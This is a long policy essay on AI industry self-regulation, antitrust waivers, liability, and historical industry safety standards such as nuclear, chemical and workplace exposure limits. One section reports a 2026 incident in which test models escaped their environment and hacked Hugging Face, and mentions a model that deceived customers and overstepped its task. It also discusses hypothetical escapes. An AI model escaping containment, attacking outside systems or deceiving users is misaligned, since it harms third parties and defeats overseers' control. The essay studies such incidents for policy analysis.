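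Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied to the leading companies a day after Amodei's essay. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology progresses. He compared their request with one from European carmakers, who won an antitrust exemption in 1985 by arguing that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also accused the large companies of wanting "cartel-like policy", as reported in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

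Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Much of their evidence is public statements, so a court would have to decide whether an essay and three favourable replies amount to an agreement.

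### Should AI companies get an antitrust waiver?

Supporters of a waiver fear that antitrust law will deter companies from useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, and that competition alone might produce a race to the bottom. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress copy the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually favours less regulation, asked the antitrust agencies for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for AI safety work. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

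Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was still under negotiation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). After Amodei's essay, the idea met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted new regulations and antitrust exemptions at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

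Most of the experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department, for example, can review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it expects to challenge it. One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety". The Chamber, a business group, published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful as a sample of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

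The experts disagreed about whether existing law can handle agreements to slow down. US courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits. Several experts thought this would protect genuine safety work. Another replied that courts might not count safety as a benefit unless it also helps competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

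If that expert is right, companies can probably share test methods safely, but agreeing to delay their models would be risky unless the law changes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thought companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

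According to Law360, companies sought a broad waiver for a coordinated slowdown. A narrow waiver for sharing information about dangerous behaviour would be much easier to justify. Neither waiver requires letting the companies decide which competitors may release a model.

### When a strict standard is right anyway

A rule can benefit the companies that wrote it and still be a good rule. In the testing example, suppose the small company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, five times the company's profit. If the tests would prevent most of that harm, they are worth their $40 million cost, even though the large company gains $20 million from the rule. If the small company can't afford the tests, it probably shouldn't release the model.

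Being small doesn't justify an exemption, since a model's danger depends more on what it can do than on its maker's revenue. But the companies that wrote the rule gain from it, which is a good reason to examine it closely. If a $5 million test would catch the same faults as the $40 million one, the small company could pass it and still make $15 million a year.

What a rule leaves out can also be evidence of its purpose. The Mises Institute's *Power and Market* observes that people may usually give medical advice without a licence if they don't charge for it, although free advice can injure a patient just as badly. It concludes that medical licensing is mainly meant to restrict competition. That goes too far, because patients may rely more on a doctor they pay. But an AI standard would deserve the same suspicion if it was strict about competitors' products and ignored equally dangerous models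 used internally by the companies that wrote it.

### How a standard can be burdensome and lax

An industry body can be too lax and still exclude competitors. It could require reports, audits and committees that cost a company $40 million a year, yet permit an accident risk ten times as high as the public would want.

Large AI companies have a reason to prefer standards that require a lot of paperwork but allow a high level of risk. They can spread the cost of paperwork over billions of dollars of revenue, but a low limit on risk could stop them from releasing their most capable models, which are likely to be the most dangerous. A small company with a fairly harmless model might fail such a standard because it can't pay for the audit, while a large company with a dangerous model passes.

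Gomez describes something similar among the credit rating agencies. The SEC officially recognised three agencies in 1975 but never published criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Protection from new competitors did not make them careful. They later gave their top rating to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis, and their reliance on fees from the companies they rated probably explains much of this leniency. The government itself had kept competitors out, so public supervision does not by itself prevent exclusion.

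The White House Accord could develop the same way if it became compulsory. Its internal team, outside auditor and board committee would each burden a small company more than a large one, and none of them limits how much risk a model may pose. A regulator would make this worse if it responded to complaints about lax standards by demanding more reports. It could instead lower the permitted risk and drop any paperwork that doesn't help measure that risk.

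## When the interests of industry and the public coincide

People who disagree about who should set the level of risk mostly disagree about four questions: whether companies bear the harm from accidents they cause, what earlier industry standards did, how AI companies have behaved so far, and whether institutions can correct the conflict of interest. If companies do bear the harm, much of the conflict disappears, because a company that expects to bear it has its own reasons to prevent accidents. The company would still lack the standing to decide how much danger strangers should accept.

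A company that causes harm can face consequences through courts, insurers, customers, the reputation of its industry, the threat of new laws, or punishment by other companies. These pressures work best on accidents that are small enough to pay for and common enough to learn from.

### Liability and its limit

If courts make a company pay for all the harm it causes, its share of the harm (s in the earlier calculation) is 100 per cent. If the company also bears the full cost of caution, it will choose the same level of risk as the public would.

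But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens liability. A person with $30,000 loses no more by causing an accident that does $100,000 of damage than by causing one that does $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since it can lose only $100 million.

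A hypothetical company shows where the limit starts to matter. It has $25 billion to lose and must pay for all the harm it causes until that money runs out. As in the earlier calculation, halving the probability of an accident doubles the cost of caution.

| Harm from one accident | Probability the public would choose | Probability the company would choose |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
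| $25 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

When an accident could do up to $25 billion in harm, the company takes as much care as the public would want, out of self-interest. It takes no extra care when the possible harm is greater. If an accident could do $10 trillion in harm, the company still spends only $5 million on precautions, which leaves an expected harm of $2 billion. The public would want it to spend $100 million, which would reduce the expected harm to $100 million.

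Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, so extra care only makes a payment less likely. Enough care removes the payment altogether under negligence, so a company may take full care even if it could never pay the full damages. In the example, a company would take full care to avoid a $100 billion accident if it had more than $25 billion, and a $10 trillion accident if it had more than $2.5 trillion.

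A negligence rule requires a court to decide how much care was enough, which is close to deciding how much risk is acceptable. The court may look at what other companies do. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that a company can use its membership of an industry programme to argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. An industry therefore has a reason to write a safety standard and to make it easy to meet.

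Courts also fail to make companies pay for a lot of the harm they cause. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Pfleiderer and Atkinson, 2026) argues that law enforcement often fails to deter companies from seriously harming society. If a company expects to pay for only one accident in five, it has about as much financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident as it would have to prevent a $2 billion one if it always paid. AI developers may pay even less often, because someone who attacks a hospital with a model's help has no reason to reveal which model they used.

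The leading AI developers are much richer than most defendants. Liability could therefore give them a good incentive to prevent accidents that cost millions of dollars, or even a few billion, if victims can trace the harm and win in court.

### Insurers and exploding boilers

An insurer can pay for harm that a company could not afford, and can charge careless companies more. Shavell found that this leads companies to take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful they are. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because its own money is no longer at risk.

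Companies that could not pay for their worst accident have little reason to insure against it. If a person with $30,000 in assets buys insurance for $100,000 of damage, 70% of the premium covers losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

Steam boilers were well suited to insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after a boiler explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured. They could look for corrosion and check the safety valve, and explosions were common enough for them to learn which faults were dangerous.

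In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler safety law in 1907, and other states began to write their own rules, which was awkward for manufacturers who sold boilers across the country. ASME, the engineering society later involved in the Hydrolevel case, formed a committee in 1911 and produced its first boiler code in 1914. Insurance engineers helped write it, and states gradually adopted it as law.

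Almost everyone with influence over the boiler code wanted fewer explosions. An explosion destroyed the factory owner's building, damaged the manufacturer's reputation and cost the insurer money. The boiler responsible was also easy to identify. The code is good evidence that an industry's engineers can write a sound safety standard under these conditions. It is weaker evidence that they would have done so without pressure, since Massachusetts had already legislated. McDonnell & Miller also later used the code against a competitor, despite the shared interest in preventing explosions.

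An insurer of frontier AI could probably price ordinary losses, such as those from a model leaking a customer's data. A biological attack would be much harder to price because there is no record of similar attacks and a new model comes out every few weeks. The insurer's inspectors could test a model's safeguards, but they would be less sure what to look for than an engineer checking a boiler for corrosion.

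### Harm that customers can see

If an AI coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer knows which product did it and can switch to another. Other customers hear about it and may switch too. The developer therefore loses money even if nobody sues, so it has a strong reason to prevent another accident.

This pressure disappears when the victim is not a customer. If an attacker uses an AI product to lock a hospital's computers, for example, the paying customer may be the attacker, who has no reason to complain about the product.

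An industry body can weaken pressure from customers even where it exists. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models an industry that investigates its own members for fraud. In the model, the threat of investigation can benefit members and leave customers worse off, because investigations replace some of the reputational damage that suspected cheats would otherwise suffer. A shared code can also create what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to see which companies are careless when all of them follow the same code on paper.

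### An accident that threatens everyone

Sometimes the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that the industry as a whole often bears the costs of failing to regulate itself. This gives companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but it also tempts each of them to leave the work to the others. Suppose a company in an industry of 20 companies could save $60 million by skipping a precaution, and the resulting scandal would cost the industry $1 billion, shared equally. The careless company would lose $50 million and still come out $10 million ahead.

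The US nuclear industry came closest to solving this problem. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at all their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of these changes, draws on interviews with more than a hundred people and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. Its title refers to the utilities' situation. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," one executive said in an article carried by Claims Journal (2010).

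The utilities also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor costs more than that plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay, up to a legal limit.

INPO sends teams to review each plant against its standards and keeps their reports confidential. Chief executives personally receive the results, which can be painful, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A plant's rating also affects what its owner pays for insurance. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems. All of INPO's directors are nuclear utility executives, and each stands to lose from an accident at somebody else's plant, so an all-industry board is less of a warning sign here than it would normally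 be.

Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, show that a typical plant improved greatly between the 1980s and about 30 years after INPO's founding. Its capacity factor, the plant's output as a share of the most it could produce, rose from 63 to 91 per cent, and automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none.

### How much credit the nuclear institute deserves

Other people credit the government or the industry's opponents. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants, and then to the stricter regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* emphasises the reforms at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its new regulations between 1979 and 1985.

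These figures cannot settle the argument, because every nuclear utility joined INPO, as NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes, and there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its rules at the same time. And a utility wants a high capacity factor and few emergency shutdowns with or without INPO, because a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. The improvement on these measures shows that INPO helped its members do something profitable, or at least did not stop them from doing it.

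It is even harder to tell how much INPO reduced the chance of a meltdown. Suppose 100 reactors run for 30 years. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of no meltdowns at all is about 74 per cent. If the yearly risk is 1 in 3,000, that chance is still 37 per cent. Three decades without a meltdown is encouraging, but it isn't enough evidence to reliably tell those two levels of risk apart.

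INPO also had a regulator behind it, so a utility that ignored its advice risked intervention by the NRC. According to the National Academies, the NRC traditionally left the management of nuclear plants largely to the utilities. After Three Mile Island, it studied plant management and considered stricter regulation while the industry was organising its own effort. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

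INPO probably deserves credit for improving training and management, which the NRC had regulated lightly. Its record does not show that an industry can make such improvements without a regulator, because INPO always operated alongside the NRC.

Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, makes the opposite complaint, that INPO cares only about safety. A plant's dues to INPO are about as large as its premium for liability insurance. In 36 pages of testimony to Congress in 2019, INPO's chief executive did not mention cost or the harm done by other ways of making electricity. If Devanney is right, INPO is an example of an industry body that serves the public poorly by being too cautious, because nuclear utilities would suffer badly from an accident but do not bear all the harm from the coal plants that run instead.

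### A safety programme without penalties

The chemical industry also had a shared reputation to protect. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join.

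Nash studied environmental codes written by US trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries that the public and government distrusted. Public anger is therefore enough to make an industry write a code. Responsible Care is a good test of whether it is also enough to make companies follow one.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it let each company set its own goals. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. According to King and Lenox, a company could comply with this code by using less paper in its offices.

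| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 companies | About 130 chemical producers in 1990 and 160 in 1996 |
| Who checked | Review teams from INPO | Each company assessed itself |
| What happened to a poor performer | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the NRC | Offers of help; expulsion was possible, but nobody had been expelled |
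| Competition between members | Limited by government regulation | Ordinary |

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit. A plant that emitted more counted as dirtier than its peers.

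Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then improved their performance relative to similar companies more slowly than non-members did. Membership may have protected companies from outside pressure whether or not they cleaned up.

The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration after the programme began. Their yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, against about 2 points for members. When King and Lenox compared individual plants instead of companies, the rise was 13 points for non-members and 6 for members.

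King and Lenox called their finding that members improved more slowly "weakly supported". It disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time, though that analysis relied on only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox had better evidence for the more modest conclusion that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other companies.

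King and Lenox suggested that the programme was protecting the wrong thing, the chemical industry's reputation. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch protect the fish they depend on, so cheating soon hurts all of them. Pollution damages the chemical industry's reputation only if people find out about it, and a trade association can improve that reputation by advertising as well as by reducing pollution.

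The association later made the programme stricter. By 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King attributes part of the reform to the research. He thinks effective programmes usually have impartial checks, a way to revise their rules and a threat from outside.

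The White House Accord falls between INPO and Responsible Care. Its six signatories can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical companies could, and they have promised outside auditors. But like Responsible Care, it lets each company set its own targets and has no penalties. AI companies also have more to gain from a competitor's accident than nuclear utilities did. A business that stops trusting OpenAI's models can move to Anthropic's within days, whereas a utility in Ohio could not win customers from the plant's owner in Pennsylvania after the Three Mile Island accident.

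### The threat of regulation

Companies often regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily so that citizens would not campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so a company can often satisfy the public with less than a law would demand. The researchers also found that companies cut toxic emissions more in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups and a law was presumably a greater threat.

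Voluntary measures can benefit both sides, since the public gets cleaner air without the expense of a political fight and companies avoid an unwelcome law. But the size of the improvement depends on how likely the law is to pass. If a law would cost a company $50 million a year and the company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of passing, the company would pay up to $20 million a year for voluntary measures that were sure to prevent it. If the chance fell to 10 per cent, it would pay up to $5 million.

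DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, found something similar in a model of financial self-regulation. An industry body that serves its members investigates fraud less often than customers would like. If the government threatens to investigate too, the body investigates more often, but "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement". *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment that supported the model's predictions, including that government oversight helps even if the government is less efficient than the industry body.

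The theory gives some support to a cautious version of self-regulation. Even a government that would regulate more clumsily than industry can improve an industry's standard by being ready to impose its own. However, companies will aim to satisfy the government rather than the people at risk, so the standard will be weak if the government demands little.

In late 2026, AI companies faced a real but uncertain threat of legislation, because Congress had three proposals before it but the president opposed such laws. If this theory is right, companies in that position would make visible promises that require little of them, and the Accord looks much like that. However, at least one signatory, Anthropic, has since asked for binding legislation, which a company trying only to prevent a law would not do. It may expect some law to pass and want to influence what the law says, or its leaders may sincerely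 want binding rules.

### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit software flaws. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. It could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

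OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings from two employees, who worried in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the opening of a *New York Times* report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

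In August, OpenAI published the results of its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the investigation also found that OpenAI had overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

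The executives' reported reply is what one would expect from people who would bear little of the harm. A delay would certainly have hurt OpenAI, while an escape was only a possibility and would mostly have harmed other companies. But this is a single case, and hindsight makes it look clearer than it was. Large companies receive many warnings, and newspapers seldom report the ones that come to nothing.

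OpenAI behaved differently after the breach, pausing GPT-6 Astra and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The embarrassment in July may have made its managers more careful, as the argument from reputation predicts. Customers also dislike a model that deceives them and oversteps its task, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra even if it ignored everyone else's safety.

Tracing the attack required help from OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, which it had reported to the police before it knew whose models were involved. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July. A less open company might have said nothing, and the attack might never have been traced to it. Reputational damage and liability both depend on someone finding out who was responsible, which is a reason to require companies to report such incidents.

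### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September, a nonprofit law group sued OpenAI in a California state court over the breach. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants the court to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

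Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked, did not bring this case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). AI companies often depend on one another as customers and partners, which may make them reluctant to sue. If victims don't sue, liability depends on public prosecutors or groups like this one, and a court may doubt whether an outside group has the right to bring the claim.

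A ruling against OpenAI would matter more for future accidents than for this one. The breach did limited damage, so compensation would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size. But if a court held a developer responsible for whatever its agents do, every developer would have a reason to watch its tests more closely. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could also benefit the public more than a payment.

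Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, expects the ignored warnings to lead to high punitive damages if OpenAI's agents cause harm and somebody sues. Punitive damages can correct for harm that victims never trace to the company. If a company pays for only one accident in five, making it pay five times the damage restores the incentive it would have had under full liability. This works only if the company can afford the larger bill, so it helps with small accidents but does almost nothing for the largest.

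### Why catastrophes are different

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made before it first sold shares, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

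The length of the list is little evidence of Anthropic's caution, because companies must tell investors what could go wrong, and a long list protects them from shareholders who later complain that they weren't warned. The reasons Anthropic gives are more informative. It said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely and hurt the business. Regulation and damage to reputation are two of the ways a company can suffer for the harm it causes, and Anthropic evidently expects both to affect it to some extent.

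Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models caused no harm. AI companies therefore depend to some degree on each other's safety, as nuclear utilities did. This gives Anthropic a reason to want stricter standards for its competitors, though it would benefit from strict standards for them even without this shared risk.

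None of this makes shareholders bear the cost of a catastrophe. An investor who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000, whether the company fails because of a data leak or because its model helped start a pandemic, but could make many times that if the company succeeds. Past a certain size of disaster, shareholders have no financial reason to prefer a safer company, apart from the disaster's effect on the rest of their lives and savings.

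Reputation fails for a different reason. Nobody can see a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose a careless company runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each year and a careful one runs a 1 in 10,000 risk. After ten years, the careless company still has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record. With clean records, both companies will look safe to customers and investors, but the careless one will have released its models sooner and made more money. Insurers have the same difficulty, since they can't learn from disasters that haven't happened.

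Small failures can partly make up for this. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach that its test environments leaked, and better monitoring might prevent a far worse escape later. The nuclear industry shares lessons from such failures, and executives in the Claims Journal article argued that a body like INPO would have helped oil companies learn from one another's drilling problems before BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. Companies have good incentives to fix failures that embarrass them, so the more a catastrophe resembles a series of smaller accidents, the more the public can rely on those incentives.

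Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller incident first. A model might refuse thousands of clumsy requests for help with a biological weapon and then assist the one expert who phrases the request well. The developer would see only successful refusals until people began to fall ill. A company could also respond to each escape it detects by closing only the gap the model used, and learn little about whether the model would try to escape another way.

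A disaster that threatened everyone would also threaten the people who run AI companies and their families. This gives them a powerful reason to be careful, even without pressure from courts or customers. But people will risk their own lives for a large enough reward, and leading the company that builds the most important technology of the century is a large reward. An executive might knowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for it. If everyone else would die too, that decision exposes about 8 billion people to the same risk, an expected loss of 8 million lives. Very few of those people would share the reward.

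## Industry-set standards that failed the public

Boiler makers and nuclear utilities had good reason to write strict standards, because an accident would have cost them a great deal. In other industries, most of the harm fell on workers, bystanders or children, and the standards were much weaker. In the United States, for example, government relied on weak private standards for chemicals in workplace air, smoke in ventilated buildings, offshore oil wells and window-blind cords.

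### Chemicals in workplace air

Since 1946, a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) has published threshold limit values, which are limits on how much of each chemical may be in the air workers breathe. The committee believes that "nearly all workers" can breathe air at the limit day after day without harm, but it does not say what percentage "nearly all" means.

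The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private organisation, despite its name. The unpaid members of its committee on exposure limits were at first government officials, but academics and industry consultants soon joined them. In the late 1980s, the committee had a budget of $30,000 a year, most of which went on travel and hotels, and it depended heavily on companies for information. No federal agency regulated hazards in general industry before 1971, and a company that measured its workers' exposure and illnesses had no duty to share the results.

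Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's published justification for each of its nearly 600 limits. For 104 chemicals, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished information from companies, and for 15 of those it had nothing else. Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that deciding what counted as heavy reliance took some judgement. They tried to get copies of the unpublished material but found far less than half of it. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee for many years, said that it had received some of the information only by telephone.

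Some of this evidence was very weak. ACGIH justified its limit on zinc stearate, a dust used in rubber factories, by stating that many years of exposure had revealed no adverse effects. The company that was the source of this claim later said that nobody had done an organised study. For ethylenimine, which caused cancer in animals, the committee had a letter from a doctor at Dow Chemical. The letter described a telephone call in which a doctor at a German manufacturer said that a study of 144 workers had found no sign of cancer. The study does not seem to have been published. The committee dropped ethylenimine from its list of animal carcinogens after 1974, when Dow was the only US producer and a Dow toxicologist sat on the committee's four-person cancer group.

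That toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson, was also mainly responsible for reviewing the limits on many of Dow's other products. DuPont's James Morgan did the same for his company's products, including dimethyl sulfate, which no other US company made. ACGIH listed such people as consultants and said they did not officially vote. They probably knew more about these chemicals than anyone else on the committee. But Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives would often "recommend a TLV much above the action levels used in their own plants". If Elkins was right, the companies already thought lower exposures were sensible and achievable.

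Companies could also mislead the committee without reporting anything false. *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (Castleman and Ziem, 1994) quotes a 1966 DuPont memo that called sending data to ACGIH "particularly important" where DuPont felt a limit was too low. A committee that receives data mainly when a company wants a higher limit will end up with limits that are too high, even if all the data are correct.

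The committee sometimes acted on such information quickly. In 1967, Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, privately warned Stokinger about the limit for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive. Kehoe wrote that he would not expose a group of men to that level "for any reason whatever". On 1 April 1968, an employee of DuPont, which made the additive, reported that workers above the limit had acceptable amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise the limit by a third.

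### How the chemical limits became law

ACGIH's limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1961, Torkelson and two colleagues reported harm to animals at 100 ppm and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee proposed the same limit a few years later. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in February 1966, 50 company representatives told Stokinger that industrial experience suggested 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then advised waiting for more experience, and the committee kept the limit at 500 ppm until 1971, when it chose 200 ppm.

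By then, the old figure was becoming law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allowed the new federal regulator, OSHA, to adopt existing standards without following its usual procedure. OSHA adopted almost all of ACGIH's 1968 list, so the first legal limit for vinyl chloride was 500 ppm.

In 1974, it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 250 and 50 ppm. OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm that year, but ACGIH did not lower its own to 5 ppm until 1977. The industry met OSHA's limit and soon resumed growing, which suggests that a much lower limit would have been affordable earlier. The committee could not have known about the cancer in 1966, and the 50 ppm limit it gave up would not have been safe either. But it had evidence of harm to animals at a fifth of the existing limit and left that limit in place for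 five more years.

The 1968 list also included an arsenic limit of 500 micrograms per cubic metre. The committee had raised it from 100 in 1948, the year British researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among arsenic workers. OSHA reduced the limit to 10 in 1978.

The asbestos limit probably did the most damage. ACGIH based its limit from 1946 to 1970 on a 1938 government survey, whose findings suggested that workers exposed below that level would eventually develop lung disease. Egilman and Reinert argue in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value* that the limit was known to be inadequate when ACGIH first proposed it. By 1964, cancer and asbestosis were killing nearly half of all asbestos insulation workers, whose average exposure was roughly at the limit. Several committee members had done paid work for asbestos companies, including confidential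 research.

The limits were also useful to manufacturers in court. A company sued by a sick worker could argue that it had expected exposures to stay below the limit and so could not have foreseen the harm. Regulators used the limits outside factories too. *The role of threshold limit values in U.S. air pollution policy* (Robinson and Paxman, 1992) traces their use during the 1980s to control pollution in the air that everyone breathes, including children and people who are already ill.

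### Did the limits follow health or existing practice?

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked ACGIH's exposure limits against the research that ACGIH itself cited. They collected papers on people with measured exposures and counted how many had suffered the effect that the limit was meant to prevent. They did this for both the 1976 and 1986 limits.

| | 1976 limits | 1986 limits |
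|---|---|---|
| Groups of people with usable data | 158 | 72 |
| Chemicals covered | 70 | 29 |
| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |
| r² between exposure (as a multiple of the limit) and share of people affected | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| r² between the limit and the exposures in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

r² runs from 0, when two quantities have no straight-line relationship, to 1, when one predicts the other exactly. If the limits had followed health effects, people exposed well above a limit should have fallen ill much more often than people exposed well below it. The 1976 data showed almost no such pattern. The limits followed the exposures in the cited studies much more closely, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many limits reflected the exposure levels factories had already achieved.

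Part of that correlation would probably appear even if the committee had considered only health, because factories tend to keep very poisonous chemicals at low concentrations, and health-based limits for those chemicals would also be low. The groups were also small, typically about 10 people, and many of the effects were mild, such as a sore throat.

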